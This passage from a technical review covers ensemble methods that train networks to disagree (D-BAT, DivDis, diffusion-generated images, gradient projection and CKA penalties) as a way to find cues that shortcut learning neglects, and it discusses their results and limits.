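| Tumour slides | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

Pagliardini and colleagues ran no seed ensembles on the datasets with a perfect shortcut because they expected every member to fail, and the earlier experiments on joined pictures suggest the same. The clothing result comes closest to showing that seeds missed a good predictor, because a network that is right about the clothing 94.8% of the time when the digit above it varies at random would be about as accurate on ordinary pictures.

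The tumour slides are natural data from several hospitals, and the test slides came from a hospital absent from the labelled data. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 80.9% and a D-BAT ensemble 91.9%. D-BAT had also seen unlabelled slides from the test hospital, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks that the seeds had missed a better rule. When the unlabelled slides came from another hospital, the D-BAT ensemble's lead shrank from 11 points to 5. NoisyStudent, a method that uses unlabelled slides without trying to make networks disagree, scored 86.7% in the comparison that Lee and colleagues quote. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from seeing more kinds of slide.

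Elsewhere the gains on natural data were modest. D-BAT raised the two-member ensemble's accuracy from 85.8% to 87.5% on the usual version of Waterbirds and from 52.0% to 52.7% on photographs of household and office items. On chest X-rays in which a drain can act as the shortcut, DivDis reached an AUC of 0.737 for patients without a drain, compared with 0.717 for a single ordinary network.

Training on disagreement also changes an ensemble's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ordinary and D-BAT ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, then tested them on photographs from CIFAR-100. The ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen label a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 92% for ordinary ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT. However, the D-BAT networks had already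 been trained to disagree on photographs from the other five CIFAR-10 classes, so their lower confidence is partly a learned response to unfamiliar photographs. It is still useful as a warning, but it doesn't measure how many rules the labelled data support.

### Generated images in place of collected ones

Suitable unlabelled images can be hard to obtain. In *Mitigating Biases with Diverse Ensembles and Diffusion Models*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) tried to generate them by training a diffusion model on the biased training set itself. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps.

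The labelled images were shapes and faces in which every cue matched the label, like those in the earlier tests of cue preference. The diffusion models trained only on these images but could produce new combinations, such as a green square when no square in the training set was green. After very little training, many of the generated images showed new combinations, but their quality was poor. After long training, the images were nearly perfect, but almost all repeated the familiar combinations. The team wanted images from a stage in between.

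They then trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks on the labelled images, adding a term that rewarded disagreement on the generated ones. They tried five versions of this term, including the mutual-information penalty from DivDis. The simplest to interpret is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big\lVert f_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j\Big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $f_m$ is the prediction of member $m$. If the predictions are probabilities, this is the disagreement term from the Brier score identity with a minus sign, so minimising it makes the members as different as the labelled loss allows.

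The comparison included ordinary ensembles, trained without a disagreement term, and ensembles whose members were trained to disagree on real images of the missing combinations. Scimeca and colleagues report that training members to disagree on generated images was enough to remove the dependence on the main shortcut, and that it produced about as much diversity as methods that need extra data.

The labelled images still don't determine how a green square should be labelled. The diffusion model can generate a picture of one, but not its label. It can generate the picture because, partway through training, it has not yet learned that certain colours and shapes always go together. The method therefore depends on a second model with a different bias from the classifiers'. To measure how often new combinations appeared, the team also used a classifier trained on all combinations, which an engineer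 with only the matched images would not have.

### Blocking the directions that earlier networks used

Yunis used no extra images. The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where the number $\sigma_i$ is the strength of part $i$, $v_i$ is the input direction it responds to and $u_i$ is the direction of its output. Yunis assumes that the strongest parts hold the features on which the network most depends.

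The first network trains normally. The method then takes the three strongest input directions from every layer except the last and stores them as the columns of a matrix $V$. A new network starts from fresh weights, and at each step the method removes the stored directions from its gradient:

$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

The method applies the same projection to the weights. When the network finishes training, the method adds that network's three strongest directions to the list and repeats the process for up to 50 rounds. In the linear model with two cues, if the first network's direction is $(1, 0)$, the projection turns a gradient $(g_1, g_2)$ into $(0, g_2)$, so the next network can learn only the second cue.

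Yunis ran this on Shah and colleagues' pictures of a digit joined to a car or truck, using small fully connected networks. Yunis tested which half a network used by replacing one half with an example from the opposite class and keeping the original label. In the early rounds, replacing the digit caused errors on nearly 100% of pictures, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. In later rounds, replacing the vehicle caused errors on more than 70% of pictures, and replacing the digit caused errors on fewer than 50%.

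The first-layer weights changed in a matching way. In the first network, their strongest directions detected whole digits. After several rounds, they picked out finer and finer curves, and eventually also responded to the vehicle.

Every network still fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, but error on ordinary held-out pictures rose from round to round. The digit and vehicle match in those pictures, so the later networks were less accurate on the kind of data that defines the near-optimal set. Later networks also had fewer input directions to use. The hidden layers had 256 units, and by round 50 the method had blocked 147 of the 256 possible input directions. According to Yunis, the networks switched to the vehicle because the signal from the digit had been destroyed. The experiment shows that a search can find the neglected cue from the labelled pictures alone, but not that it can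 do so without losing accuracy.

A second test of the later networks was less decisive. Yunis trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks at a time. Accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds, with a spread of 3.9 points in the late-round result. The early networks had evidently retained some information about the vehicle, although Yunis cautions that the added classifier was almost large enough to learn the task by itself.

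Two variations failed to recover the vehicle. One treated each weight matrix as a long list of numbers and made the new gradient perpendicular to the old lists. Such a large space has so many perpendicular directions that this constraint hardly restricts the network. The other used Muon, an optimizer that gives weaker directions a larger share of each update. Networks trained with it kept relying on the digit, so strengthening the weaker directions was not enough while the stronger ones remained available.

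### Larger image networks and language models

The projection method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis tried it in the comparison of joined features described earlier, which used ResNet-18 networks trained on ten ImageNet classes and tested on CIFAR-100 photographs. Ten networks trained by projection reached an accuracy of 0.304, compared with 0.298 for ordinary seeds, and the difference was only slightly larger than the spread in either figure. They were also about as similar to one another as ordinary seeds.

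A likely reason is that reordering a network's hidden units can make its weight directions perpendicular without changing its features. Yunis therefore replaced the projection with a penalty on a similarity score called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' internal signals for the same batch of images, with one row per image and the averages subtracted. The linear version of the score is

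$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\big(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}\big)}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}.$$

The matrix $XX^{\top}$ records which images the network represents in similar ways, and reordering the units doesn't change it. As each new network trained, the method compared it with a randomly chosen earlier one and added the resulting score to the loss.

This raised accuracy to 0.357, six points above the ordinary seeds. That is the best result from many settings, but the gap is far larger than the spread. It is good evidence that ten ordinary runs fail to learn some of the usable information in the photographs. We can't tell from it whether the members used different shortcuts, because the test measured how well their joined features transferred to a new task and did not put cues in conflict.

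Yunis then trained ensembles of six small language models on a collection of simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Yunis tried several penalties meant to make the models differ, each with its own settings to tune. The table shows the lowest loss each approach reached.

| Training | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Ordinary seeds | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| CKA penalty | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Reward for different predictions | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
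| More weight on an earlier model's mistakes | 7.65 ± 0.02 |
| More weight where an earlier model was uncertain | 7.65 ± 0.02 |

None of these is a clear improvement, and giving some members more weight in the average didn't help either. Only one of the thesis chapter's benefits extended to language modelling, although the chapter's summary says that its benefits do. An ensemble of small models did better on Wikipedia than a single model three times as wide, but ordinary seeds already provide that benefit.

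The CKA penalty made the language models' internal representations less alike, but the gradients of their prediction loss stayed as similar as before. Yunis concludes that the models satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much. In the image networks, the gradients diverged too.

These null results don't show that ordinary seeds had already found everything. At least one of the penalties failed to produce different models, so it could not have revealed what the seeds had missed. The test was also very hard for models this small. If the loss is in nats, a loss of 7.68 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2,200 equally likely tokens.

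### When forced disagreement does harm

Some differences between networks are not useful. In the linear model, the weights $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ both fit inputs of the form $y(1, 1)$ exactly. Their dot product is −4, so a penalty on similar gradients is lower for them than for the single-cue solutions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose dot product is 0. Yet each counts one good cue as evidence against the correct label.

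Networks can also disagree on unlabelled images without having learned different cues. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when it is easier for a network to distinguish the unlabelled images from the training images than to learn another cue. The network could then follow colour on images that look like the training set and reverse its answer on the rest. The DivDis penalty discourages simple reversal, but a head that gave arbitrary answers on the unlabelled images would still satisfy it.

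Abe and colleagues objected in 2023 that forcing members apart can also damage members that were already good. Suppose five networks each give a probability of 0.99 to the correct one of two labels. Their average has a Brier score of 0.0002. Pushing one network down to 0.5 increases the disagreement, but it also raises the ensemble's score to 0.023, which is more than a hundred times worse. Networks that are nearly always right have little to gain from differing on familiar data.

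DivDis and D-BAT partly answer this objection by encouraging disagreement only on the unlabelled images, and D-BAT's score on CIFAR-10 fell by less than a point, which suggests that the harm can be small. The gradient penalty acts on the training examples, and the best score on the digit block fell by about four points. Yunis similarly objects that directly rewarding different predictions pushes models to disagree even when they are right. The thesis also cites 2026 work by Mandal and colleagues in which training each member better helped more than adding members.

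Training all the members at once creates another risk. If the loss applies only to their average, two members can output 11 and −9 for a target of 1, and the average is perfect although neither member is usable. Yunis trained the members one at a time, citing a 2023 study by Jeffares and colleagues as evidence that joint training easily collapses to poor solutions. Pagliardini and colleagues did the same after finding joint training unstable. Joint training did work for the four-block pictures and DivDis, but in both cases each classifier had to fit the labels by itself.

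The choice of unlabelled images can matter as much as the method. On the pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other subjects instead of cars and trucks. On the pictures with coats and dresses, a similar change lowered accuracy by only about six points. Pretraining sets a further limit because, as Pagliardini and colleagues point out, a classifier cannot recover a cue that its fixed pretrained network has discarded. Teney and colleagues' classifiers for natural images all used features from such a network.

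### What has to come from outside the labelled data

The labels can't show which cue is intended, however many cues a search finds. Teney and colleagues point out that the same labelled photographs of activities could just as well have been meant for recognising places. A diversity penalty can produce one classifier for activities and another for places, but someone still has to specify which is wanted.

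The methods bring in outside information at different stages. Teney and colleagues add it after training, when an engineer can test the collection on a small labelled sample from the new setting or inspect which parts of the image each network uses. Lee and colleagues need very little after training. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, a single label was enough to pick the better head, as long as the heads disagreed on that image. But they had already used outside information to choose the unlabelled images, which they describe as specifying the kinds of variation that matter most. In the experiments with generated images, that information came from the diffusion model's tendency to recombine familiar properties.

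Measuring uncertainty doesn't require choosing between the members of an ensemble. If one network uses colour and another uses shape, their disagreement about the red square can serve as the measure. But the amount of disagreement depends on the strength of the penalty, the number of members and the unlabelled images, all of which the engineer can change while the labelled data stay the same.

An unrestricted search would not solve this problem. In the linear model, the weights $(1 + c, -c)$ fit the training inputs perfectly for every value of $c$, and they output $1 + 2c$ on the conflict input $(1, -1)$. For any answer on that input, there is therefore a predictor that gives it and still fits the training data perfectly. To get a finite measure of ambiguity, someone has to decide which of these predictors are reasonable, and the labelled data can't settle that.
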